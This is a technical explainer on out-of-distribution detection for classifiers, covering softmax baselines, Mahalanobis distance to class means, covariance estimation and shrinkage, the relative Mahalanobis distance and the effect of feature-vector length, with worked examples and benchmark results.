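# Feature-distance and density-based detectors of unfamiliar inputs

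## What counts as an unfamiliar input, and how a detector is scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the same source as the model's training data. Inputs from that source are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). Feature-distance detectors measure how far the model's internal representation of an input lies from its representations of the training examples. Density-based detectors fit a probability density to the training data, or to those representations, and flag inputs where the density is low. A third family uses only the classifier's output. Papers as recent as *Geometry over Density* (2026) still divide the field along these lines.

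A classifier needs a detector because it can only choose from a fixed list of classes. For example, a network trained to sort photographs into cat, dog and horse has no "none of these" option when it is given a chest X-ray. Its last layer computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities always add up to one. If the X-ray produces logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse, the network outputs "cat" with a probability of 94%. That probability only compares cat with dog and horse, and does not measure whether the training data contained anything like an X-ray.

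Softmax also turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability, because it exponentiates them. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. They also found that the top probability tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on ID ones, by enough to make a usable detector, which has been the baseline for later methods.

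There is a mathematical reason not to rely too heavily on the top probability. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it eventually stays in one region, where each logit changes at a constant rate. For almost any starting input, the gap between the largest logit and the rest then grows without limit, and the top probability approaches 1. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but measurements also show high confidence on unfamiliar images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of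 small photographs in ten everyday classes, had an average top probability of 0.949 on its own test images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on noise.

### Comparing features instead of answers

A detector can instead check whether the X-ray resembles anything in the training data. Detectors usually compare feature vectors rather than raw pixels, because two pictures of the same cat can differ in nearly every pixel. A network processes its input in layers, and the list of numbers a layer produces is the input's feature vector, or embedding, at that layer. The most common choice is the penultimate features, the vector just before the final classification layer.

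The penultimate feature vector contains information that the softmax probabilities don't. In ResNet-18, an image network common in this research, this vector has 512 numbers. With ten classes, the probabilities depend only on nine independent differences between logits, so the feature vector can move in at least 503 independent directions without changing any probability. An X-ray could therefore match a cat image exactly in the nine directions that affect the probabilities and still be far from every cat image in the others.

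An input from a different source may not land far from the training features, because training rewards only features that separate the training classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, and their features largely overlapped. A standard distance score ranked a random dog as less familiar than a random image of the known classes 53.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They object to the whole approach because being far from the training features and coming from a different source are different properties, and a detector measures the first as a stand-in for the second. How often the two coincide has to be measured, and depends heavily on the network and the kind of unfamiliar input.

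### New classes, changed appearances, near and far

For a long time, papers defined "a different source" only loosely. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that runs some 40 detectors under common conditions, proposed a formal definition. A source is OOD if practically all of what it produces falls in a region where the ID source has practically no probability. Pictures of cars meet this condition for a dataset of labeled animals. An odd photograph of a cat is still ID, though it may be an outlier, which is a rare product of the ID source.

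The definition compares two sources, but a detector receives one image at a time. For single images, *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) uses the working rule that an image is OOD if it contains no object from any of the trained classes, not even in the background. For a classifier with a "plane" class but no "sky" class, a photograph of empty sky is therefore OOD, but a photograph of the sky with a plane in it is not.

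This rule considers only the class of an input. A blurred photograph of a dog, or a drawing of one, differs from the training photographs but still shows a dog. Researchers call this kind of change a covariate shift, and the arrival of new classes a semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues count the blurred dog as ID because a person labeling it would still write "dog". Most detectors do not separate the two kinds of shift well. When the same group added corrupted and restyled images of known classes to the ID side of their ImageNet test, the scores of most detectors fell by more than 10%. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) likewise found that detectors could not flag a large share of new classes without also flagging a large share of known classes in changed form. This is a fault if the operator wants blurred dogs labeled, but it may be useful if the operator wants to know when a camera lens is dirty.

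Some new classes are much closer to the training data than others. For the classifier of cats, dogs and horses, a zebra is near-OOD and the X-ray is far-OOD. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, defines near-OOD sets as differing from the ID data only in their classes, and far-OOD sets as also looking obviously different. Both terms are relative to the training data, so the zebra would be ID for a classifier of hoofed animals. The distinction is less principled on large datasets. ImageNet has a thousand classes of every sort, which makes closeness in meaning hard to judge, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD detection on ImageNet is therefore harder than far-OOD detection partly by definition.

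### From features to a decision

Nearly all the detectors that work on features follow the same four steps.

1. Run the training examples through the finished network and collect their feature vectors.
2. Fit a summary of those vectors. This may be the average vector of each class with a measure of spread, or a probability density, or simply the whole stored collection.
3. Run a new input through the same network and compute a score from its feature vector and the summary, such as a distance or a negative log density.
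4. Compare the score with a threshold, and reject the input if it is less familiar than the threshold allows.

This is a post-hoc detector, meaning it doesn't change the network's weights, so one can add it to a model that somebody else trained. The system's designers decide what happens after a rejection, such as withholding an answer or calling in a person.

The threshold can be set from ID data alone, without examples of unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) sets it so that 95% of ID examples pass. These examples should not have been used in the first two steps. For example, if a detector scores an input by its distance to the nearest stored example, each training example is its own nearest neighbor and scores zero, so a threshold set on those scores would reject almost every new input. Even a properly set 95% threshold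 rejects 5% of ID inputs, or about 500 of 10,000 ordinary photographs a day.

Distance and density sound like rival ideas, but in the simplest case they are the same one. Let f(x) be the feature vector of an input x, with d entries, and fit a single Gaussian (the bell curve in d dimensions) with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the training features vary in each direction and together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the distance to the mean with each direction scaled by that variation:

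D²(x) = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

and the negative logarithm of the Gaussian density p is

−log p(f(x)) = ½ D²(x) + ½ log det Σ + (d/2) log 2π.

The last two terms do not depend on x, so ranking inputs by distance or by density gives the same order. A detector needs only this order and a threshold.

Distance and density are no longer equivalent when different parts of the data have different spreads. In one dimension, a point two standard deviations from the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of 2 whatever the standard deviation, but its density is 0.054 if the standard deviation is 1 and 0.0054 if it is 10. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, avoided this discrepancy by giving all classes one shared covariance matrix, which let them describe their distance to the closest class as a log density.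 Other methods use only a distance or only a density. The distance to the k-th nearest training example involves no density formula, although Sun and colleagues regard it as an estimate of density because it is short where training examples are crowded. Some neural networks compute a density directly, without using a distance.

### AUROC and FPR95

To test a detector, researchers score a set of ID inputs and a set of OOD inputs and see how well the scores separate them. Here are ten of each, invented for illustration, with larger scores for less familiar inputs:

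| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 16 |
| OOD | 7, 10, 12, 13, 14, 15, 17, 18, 19, 20 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD input scores as less familiar than a random ID input. There are 100 possible pairs of one OOD and one ID input. The OOD input with score 7 is above six of the ID inputs, the one with 10 is above eight, the four from 12 to 15 are above nine each, and the last four are above all ten. That makes 6 + 8 + 36 + 40 = 90 pairs, an AUROC of 90%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the share of pairs ranked correctly.

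FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. With only ten ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all ten, which requires a threshold of 16. Six of the ten OOD scores are below 16, so the FPR95 is 60%. Most of this error is due to one outlying ID input. A threshold of 11 would reject that input and accept only two OOD inputs.

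So the same detector can score well on one measure and poorly on the other, and this happens with real data too. When Hein and colleagues used the top probability of their CIFAR-10 network to detect house numbers, the AUROC was 85%, but a threshold that let through 95% of the ordinary test images also let through 78% of the house numbers (the FPR95).

FPR95 values can't always be compared across papers, because papers differ on which class is positive. Yang and colleagues treat ID as positive, as in the example above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. On the invented scores, their FPR95 is 40% instead of 60%. AUROC is the same either way, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out.

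Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in use. Suppose 100 OOD images arrive each day among the 10,000 ordinary photographs, and the detector has an excellent FPR95 of 20%. It flags 80 of the OOD images and 500 of the ordinary photographs, so only about one in seven flagged images is OOD.

### The datasets that recur

Most experiments pair one ID dataset with several others that are meant to share none of its classes, though some older pairings do overlap. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. CIFAR-100 is the same size but has 100 classes. Both come from the same larger collection and look alike, so each is a standard near-OOD test for the other. SVHN, the set of house-number photographs in Hein and colleagues' experiment, is a far-OOD test for both.

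In this literature, ImageNet usually means ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Finding pictures that contain nothing from any of those classes is laborious. To build NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), Bitterwolf and colleagues checked every image by eye, and the final dataset has 5,879 images in 64 classes.

The usual test for text is CLINC, a dataset of short requests of the kind people make to a digital assistant, from *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019). It has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, such as transferring money or asking for a joke, and 1,200 out-of-scope requests that match none of them, such as "How are my sports teams doing". The out-of-scope requests resemble the others in style and often in topic, so they are closer to near-OOD than to far-OOD.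 In the original tests, the best classifier assigned about 96% of the supported requests to the right intent, but no system caught more than 66% of the out-of-scope ones.

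## Mahalanobis distance to the class means

A single Gaussian suits data that form one cluster. The features of a classifier usually form one cluster per class, and the overall mean may lie in a gap between clusters where there are no training examples at all. Lee and colleagues therefore measured the distance to the mean of every class and kept the smallest. Their procedure is:

1. Run the training examples through the network and average the penultimate features of each class c. This gives the class mean μ_c.
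2. Subtract from each feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all N differences together. This is the tied covariance: Σ = (1/N) × the sum over all training examples i of (f(xᵢ) − μ_c)(f(xᵢ) − μ_c)ᵀ, where c is the class of example i.
3. For a new input x, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean: D_c²(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).
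4. Use the smallest of these distances as the score. A large value means that the input is far from every class.

A small example shows how the covariance affects the distance. Suppose a class has mean (0, 0) and a diagonal covariance matrix with entries 4 and 0.25, so the training features have a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is unremarkable, while the second is four standard deviations away.

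### Where the Gaussian assumption comes from

Lee and colleagues justified the score by a link between Gaussians and softmax. Suppose that the features z of each class c follow a Gaussian with mean μ_c and the tied covariance Σ, and that class c makes up a share β_c of the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given z is proportional to

β_c exp(−½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)).

The normalizing constant of the Gaussian is missing here because it depends only on Σ, so it is the same for every class and cancels. Multiplying out the exponent gives three terms:

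−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

The first term does not depend on the class, so it cancels too. This leaves exactly a softmax layer, which is exp(w_cᵀz + b_c) divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes, with w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c. If each class had its own covariance, the first term would not cancel and the logits would be quadratic in z.

A softmax layer can fit the data perfectly even if the classes are not Gaussian, because it models only the probability of each class given z, not how common inputs with that z are. For example, suppose a single feature z is spread evenly between −3 and 3, and an input belongs to class A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and otherwise to class B. A softmax layer fits this perfectly, though neither class has a bell-shaped distribution. The term that cancelled, zᵀΣ⁻¹z, grows as z moves away from all the data, so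 the classifier's weights can't be used to check the part of the Gaussian model that a detector needs most.

Lee and colleagues claimed only that the features "might" be Gaussian. As evidence, they showed that assigning each test image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as the softmax layer. This is weak evidence, because the nearest mean can be the right one even if the clusters aren't Gaussian. A conference reviewer complained that the paper neither tested the Gaussian assumption nor gave a reason for sharing one covariance across classes.

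Later tests went against both assumptions. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, trained a digit classifier with only two final features so they could plot them. The classes spread out from the origin like spokes, so no single covariance matrix fits them all. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, measured how far the variances of individual classes depart from the shared ones in large ImageNet models, where zero means perfect agreement. The vision transformer ViT-B16 scored 0.05, while SwinV2-B scored 0.26 and DeiT3-B scored 0.24. The distance also worked much better on the ViT, with an FPR95 on NINCO of 31.3% against 58.2% for SwinV2-B, although SwinV2-B was the more accurate classifier. They propose rescaling the features to unit length (L2 normalization) as a remedy.

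### Two additions and the 2018 results

The published detector had two further parts. The first is input pre-processing, which changes the image slightly before scoring it. The detector finds the closest class mean, computes how the distance to it depends on each pixel, and shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that reduces the distance:

x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ D_c²(x)).

It then scores x̂ instead of x. This helps if familiar images move toward their class mean more readily than unfamiliar ones. Lee and colleagues showed that it helped in practice but did not explain why.

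The second addition combines several layers. At the end of each block of the network, the detector averages each channel over the image, which leaves one number per channel. It fits class means and a tied covariance to these vectors, computes one score per layer, and takes a weighted sum of the scores. A logistic regression learns the weights from examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Early layers retain details that the final features may have lost, and on some datasets they gave better scores than the final layer.

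The main comparison was with ODIN, an earlier detector that also perturbs the image but uses the top softmax probability, after dividing the logits by a constant. These are the results for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set:

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 96.7% | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 93.9% | 45.5% |
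| Mahalanobis with pre-processing | 98.3% | 7.7% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 98.4% | 8.6% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 99.1% | 3.6% |

The plain distance beat the softmax baseline but lost clearly to ODIN, so the record result depended on the additions, which needed tuning. For this table, Lee and colleagues chose ε and the layer weights using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 images from SVHN, the same OOD dataset they then tested the detector on. They tuned ODIN on OOD images too, so the comparison was even, but neither detector was tested on an unfamiliar kind of input. The same reviewer objected that, once you know what the OOD set looks like, this is "just a typical toy problem of two class classification".

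With this tuning, the full method beat ODIN in all 18 combinations of two networks, three training sets and three OOD sets. In the paper's main example, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on LSUN, a set of scene photographs, the FPR95 fell from 54.4% with ODIN to 9.1% with the full method.

Lee and colleagues also ran a fairer version that needs no OOD data, tuning on adversarial examples instead. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make the classifier fail. Theirs came from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error. When both methods were tuned this way, the full method still beat ODIN in every comparison, and on many pairs it did only slightly worse than when tuned on OOD images. But for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the FPR95 rose from 9.1% to 43.4% on LSUN and from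 8.1% to 58.1% on SVHN.

Tuning on the wrong OOD set can be worse still. Kamoi and Kobayashi fitted the layer weights on SVHN and tested the detector on LSUN, again with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. The AUROC was 43.4%, worse than guessing, compared with 98.2% after tuning on LSUN. Weights fitted on LSUN still gave 92.5% on SVHN. In *IGEOOD*, Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022) retested the full method on a wider collection of OOD sets. Its FPR95 averaged 18.9% with OOD tuning and 23.0% with adversarial tuning. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the averages were 29.6% and 42.6%, with standard deviations of at least 30 points across OOD sets.

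### What later users dropped

Most later users kept the distance and dropped the layer weights. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, used only the penultimate layer because fitting the weights required OOD samples. Without any OOD tuning, the distance beat ODIN on 12 of their 16 dataset pairs, a good result, though in 2018 it had won every comparison. *WDiscOOD* (2023) also dropped the pre-processing, after finding that both the weights and the pre-processing made results worse on large-scale benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues addressed the tuning problem by choosing settings on OOD images whose classes do not appear in the test. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) defines the Mahalanobis score as only the four steps above.

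The layer combination is still in use. On the medical images of *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), it was the best detector overall, while the single-layer distance came fourth. Crude differences in brightness may explain part of this result, since the same paper notes that simple methods based on the distribution of pixel intensities can do about as well as methods that use deep layers. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026), which has its own way of combining layers, advises caution about those results. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) runs both versions as baselines and fits the layer weights on FGSM examples.

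### Which directions carry the signal

If the features aren't Gaussian, why does the distance work at all? Kamoi and Kobayashi looked for the answer by splitting it into parts. A covariance matrix has d perpendicular eigenvectors u₁, …, u_d, which are the directions along which the training features vary independently of one another, in the sense of having no correlation. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along uᵢ. The squared distance is then a sum with one term per direction:

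D²(x) = Σᵢ (uᵢᵀ(f(x) − μ))² / λᵢ

The Σ in this formula denotes a sum. In the two-point example, the eigenvectors are the two axes and the eigenvalues are 4 and 0.25. Under the formula, a small step in a direction where the training data hardly vary can count for more than a large step in a direction where they vary a lot.

Kamoi and Kobayashi applied this to the 512 final features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The nine directions with the largest variance accounted for about 70% of the total. A simple classifier using only those nine directions was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512. Using the other 503, it was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. Ten logits have nine independent differences, so the class information is expected to fit in nine directions.

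Detection showed the opposite pattern. With SVHN as the OOD set, the full distance had an AUROC of 93.9%. Using only directions 10 to 512 gave 94.1%, and using only the first nine gave 88.1%, slightly less than the Euclidean distance. A single Gaussian fitted to all the data, without labels, also reached 93.9%, so the class means mattered little. SVHN features varied more than CIFAR-10 features even along directions where the CIFAR-10 features varied very little, and dividing by a small eigenvalue magnifies such differences.

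This weakens the original rationale, which derived the score from the way a softmax layer separates classes. It also suggests that the distance and ODIN capture different information and should work better together. They did in most of Kamoi and Kobayashi's tests. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and layer weights fitted on SVHN, adding ODIN's score to the original method raised the AUROC on LSUN from 86.1% to 98.4%.

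The finding holds for far-OOD inputs such as house numbers but seems to reverse for near-OOD ones. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, repeated the analysis with CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The two sets differed along the 120 directions of largest variance and looked similar along the rest. The full distance had an AUROC of about 75%. Keeping only the top 76 directions raised it to 79.7%, and removing top directions lowered it. The label-free Gaussian, which had done well on SVHN, fell to 52.9%, close to guessing. An unfamiliar animal photographed in the same style as the familiar ones presumably differs from them in the features that separate animals, so hundreds of other directions only add noise to the distance. Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance to cancel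 the contribution of those directions.

### Too many dimensions, too few examples

The distance also needs a good estimate of Σ, and small eigenvalues are the hardest part to estimate. A covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries. When it is estimated from n examples with a single mean, it has at most n − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so with fewer examples than features it is singular and has no inverse. ImageNet has about 1,200 training images per class, and a ResNet-101 has 2,048 final features, so a separate covariance matrix for each class would be singular. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out that tying the covariance avoids this by pooling all the classes. This is a practical reason to share the matrix even if the classes have different shapes.

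Having more examples than features is not enough for a good estimate. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) fitted a mean and covariance to 5,000 training points drawn from a Gaussian in 2,000 dimensions. New points from the same Gaussian had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the training points. By standard formulas, with n training points in d dimensions, the squared distances of the training points always average exactly d, here 2,000, because the mean and covariance are fitted to those points. The expected squared distance of a new point is d(n + 1)/(n − d − 2), which is about 3,340 here and falls to about 2,220 with 20,000 training points.

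A threshold set on held-out examples allows for this gap but does not correct the uneven weighting of directions. In this simulation every true eigenvalue is 1, while random-matrix theory predicts estimates between roughly 0.14 and 2.7. The detector divides by these estimates, so by chance alone it gives some directions about twenty times the weight of others.

Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that estimation error makes near-OOD inputs undetectable. Their simulation supports this when data are very scarce. With two classes, 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples per class, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was about 50%, while a detector based on neighboring points stayed above 80%. With more data, the number of dimensions matters at least as much as estimation error. In one of their tests, the OOD points were shifted by 8 units, which adds 64 to the true squared distance. In 2,000 dimensions,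 the squared distance of familiar points has a standard deviation of about 63, so the two groups would overlap heavily even if the detector had the exact covariance.

Their results on real networks point the same way. They compared four distances on a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100. "Diagonal" means that the detector uses the variance of each feature but ignores correlations. The figures are AUROCs:

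| Distance to class mean | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 93.0% | 87.4% | 75.2% | 73.3% |
| Diagonal, per class | 86.6% | 86.3% | 85.9% | 69.8% |
| Full covariance, tied | 91.1% | 78.2% | 81.8% | 65.7% |
| Full covariance, per class | 89.3% | 85.9% | 81.3% | 69.4% |

None of the four distances is best in every comparison, and the one with the tied covariance is the worst on both near-OOD pairs. Estimation error is probably not the main cause, because on the CIFAR-10 network, pooling the classes had reduced the gap between training and held-out distances to about the same size as with the Euclidean distance, which uses no covariance. Ren and colleagues' explanation, that uninformative directions mask the useful ones, fits better.

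Estimation error does matter when training data are scarce. When Tajwar and colleagues kept only 10% of each training set, the Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 3 of 16 dataset pairs, down from 12 with the full sets. They attributed the drop to the covariance estimate. Lee and colleagues, however, had reported that their detector still performed well with few training images. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) studied text classifiers with only five examples per class and found that detection was poor when the covariance was estimated from just 60 examples.

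One way to handle a singular matrix is to use the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and gives every other direction zero weight. With 60 examples, at most 59 directions then affect the score. The training examples don't vary along the remaining directions, so a detector should flag a new input that does, but the input can differ by any amount along them without changing its score.

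Shrinkage is usually a better repair. It mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ_α = (1 − α) Σ + α (tr Σ / d) I.

Here tr Σ / d is the average eigenvalue and α is between 0 and 1. Every eigenvalue moves toward the average, so none is zero if α is positive. In the two-point example, the average is 2.125. With α = 0.1, the eigenvalues 4 and 0.25 become about 3.81 and 0.44, and the squared distances change from 1 and 16 to about 1.05 and 9.1. At α = 1, all directions count equally, so the ranking is the same as with Euclidean distance.

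The usual way to choose α is Ledoit and Wolf's formula, which aims to minimize the expected squared error of the covariance matrix and needs only the training data. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) used it to find anomalous images, and *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) applies it to a tied covariance for the objects that an object detector finds in an image. But the most accurate covariance matrix may not make the best detector of unfamiliar inputs. Shrinkage raises the smallest eigenvalues by the largest proportion, so it reduces the weight of the low-variance directions in which Kamoi and Kobayashi found the signal for house numbers. Projecting the features onto their leading directions before fitting, as the 2019 paper on deep features did, removes such directions completely. That paper kept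 99.5% of the variance and sometimes discarded up to 90% of the dimensions.

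## Correcting the Mahalanobis distance: a background model and normalized features

The Mahalanobis distance sums contributions from every direction in feature space, and for near-OOD inputs most of these contributions are noise. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, only about 120 directions helped separate the two datasets. Keeping only the leading directions would require choosing how many to keep. Ren and colleagues avoided that choice by subtracting a second distance that contains the same noise.

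### The relative Mahalanobis distance

The second distance comes from a background model, which is a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features without their class labels. Call its mean μ₀ and its covariance Σ₀, and let D₀²(x) be the squared Mahalanobis distance to it. The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) is

RMD(x) = min_c D_c²(x) − D₀²(x),

and a large value again means that the input is unfamiliar.

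Up to a constant, this is a likelihood ratio. Write p_c for the density of class c's Gaussian and p₀ for the density of the background. Taking the logarithm of both densities and subtracting gives

D_c²(x) − D₀²(x) = −2 log(p_c(f(x)) / p₀(f(x))) + log det Σ₀ − log det Σ.

The last two terms are the same for every input and, because the classes share Σ, for every class. RMD therefore ranks inputs by how much better the closest class fits them than the background model does. Ren and colleagues took the idea from detectors that compare the likelihoods of two generative models.

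The noise cancels because Σ₀ equals Σ plus the covariance of the class means. If all the class means coincide along a direction, the two covariances are the same there, so that direction contributes about equally to both distances and almost nothing to their difference. Where the class means are spread out, the background variance is larger, so subtracting the background distance leaves most of the class distance.

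Ren and colleagues showed the effect on simulated data with 1,024 dimensions. Two classes had means of −1 and 1 along the first axis and the same mean along the other 1,023, with a standard deviation of 0.25 on every axis. The OOD points were centered on −3 and 3 along the first axis and had the same distribution as the classes on the others. An OOD point was therefore about eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean on the first axis, which adds about 64 to its squared distance. But the other axes make the squared distance of any point fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 45, so the plain distance had an AUROC of only 83.1%, while RMD separated the OOD points from the two classes perfectly.

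On real data the gains were smaller and depended on how the network had been trained. One of the tests uses DNA sequences of 250 letters, where the network learns ten classes of bacteria and the OOD sequences come from 60 other classes. The figures are AUROCs, and the training set comes first in each pair:

| Test | Network | Mahalanobis | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 74.9% | 81.0% |
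| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | Trained from scratch | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Genomics | Trained from scratch | 53.1% | 69.0% |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, pretrained only | 67.2% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| CLINC | BERT, pretrained only | 75.5% | 92.0% |
| CLINC | BERT, fine-tuned | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| Genomics | BERT-style, pretrained only | 48.5% | 60.4% |
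| Genomics | BERT-style, fine-tuned | 55.9% | 72.0% |

For the three networks trained from scratch, the top softmax probability had AUROCs of 80.1%, 89.3% and 66.5%. The plain distance did worse than this baseline on all three tests, and RMD did slightly better.

On the genomics data, the plain distance also got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the network became more accurate. After 50,000 training steps, the network trained from scratch classified 82.2% of test sequences correctly, and the distance had an AUROC of 66.2%. After 500,000 steps, accuracy had risen to 85.7%, but the AUROC had fallen to 53.1%. RMD's AUROC rose with accuracy and then leveled off.

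Fine-tuning, which continues the training of a pretrained network on the ID classes, removed the gain on CIFAR and CLINC in the table. Genomics is the clear exception. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes features that don't help to tell classes apart, which leaves little for RMD to cancel. They also report a gain after fine-tuning for BiT, a pretrained image network, from 81.4% to 84.6% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. However, they give the same two figures for BiT before fine-tuning, so one pair may be a copying error.

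*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) later found a similar pattern in ImageNet models. One model was a version of the image network EVA02 trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection than ImageNet-1K. RMD reduced its average FPR95 from 56.5% to 36.7%. For a version trained further on ImageNet-1K, RMD reduced it only from 40.8% to 40.3%.

### What RMD forgives

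Subtracting the background distance can hide how far a point lies from the class, as the two-point example shows. The class had mean (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25 along the two axes. Suppose the other classes lie on either side of it along the first axis, so that the background also has mean (0, 0) but variances of 9 and 0.25. The point (2, 0) then scores 4/4 − 4/9 ≈ 0.56, while (0, 2) scores 16 − 16 = 0, as does even (0, 100). The plain distance ranked (0, 2) as much less familiar than (2, 0), but RMD ranks it as more familiar.

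RMD thus ignores any departure, however large, along directions in which the known classes do not differ. This makes sense if the unfamiliar inputs are new classes of the same general kind, because they probably differ from the known classes in the same ways the known classes differ from one another. It makes less sense for house numbers, where Kamoi and Kobayashi found the distinguishing signal in directions that carry almost no class information.

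The ImageNet tests of Müller and Hein show both effects. For a ResNet-50, RMD lowered the average FPR95 on the two near-OOD sets from 75.5% to 64.6%, but raised it on the three far-OOD sets from 32.2% to 61.2%. This ResNet-50 is an extreme case. Averaged over all 44 of their models, RMD lowered the near-OOD FPR95 from 62.5% to 58.8% and raised the far-OOD FPR95 from roughly 29% to 30%.

### Long and short feature vectors

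RMD still assumes that every class is Gaussian with the same covariance. Müller and Hein examined where this assumption fails and found that the main cause was the length of the feature vectors (the square root of the sum of their squared entries).

Vectors from a high-dimensional Gaussian nearly all have about the same length, because random variation in the individual entries largely averages out. If the mean is μ and the covariance is Σ, the squared length averages tr Σ + ‖μ‖². For example, a Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction produces vectors of length about 32, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Müller and Hein drew samples from the Gaussians that the detector had fitted to the features of SwinV2-B, an ImageNet model with 1,024 features. The samples hardly varied in length, but the real training features varied widely, both between and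 within classes.

A single covariance matrix for all classes underestimates the spread of classes with long, widely scattered feature vectors and overestimates the spread of classes with short ones. In SwinV2-B, long vectors received large Mahalanobis distances and short vectors received small ones, whether or not the images were familiar, so OOD images with short vectors were scored as familiar.

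To test this directly, Müller and Hein multiplied the features of the OOD images by a constant and left the ID features alone. Doubling the OOD features made the detector catch every OOD image, and halving them made it accept every one. It still accepted them all when the constant was zero, which turns every OOD image into the same vector of zeros. This can happen because a familiar image deviates a little from its class mean in each of the 1,024 directions, which adds up to a squared distance of about 1,024. The zero vector differs from a class mean only by that mean, and the resulting squared distance is evidently below the threshold for at least one class.

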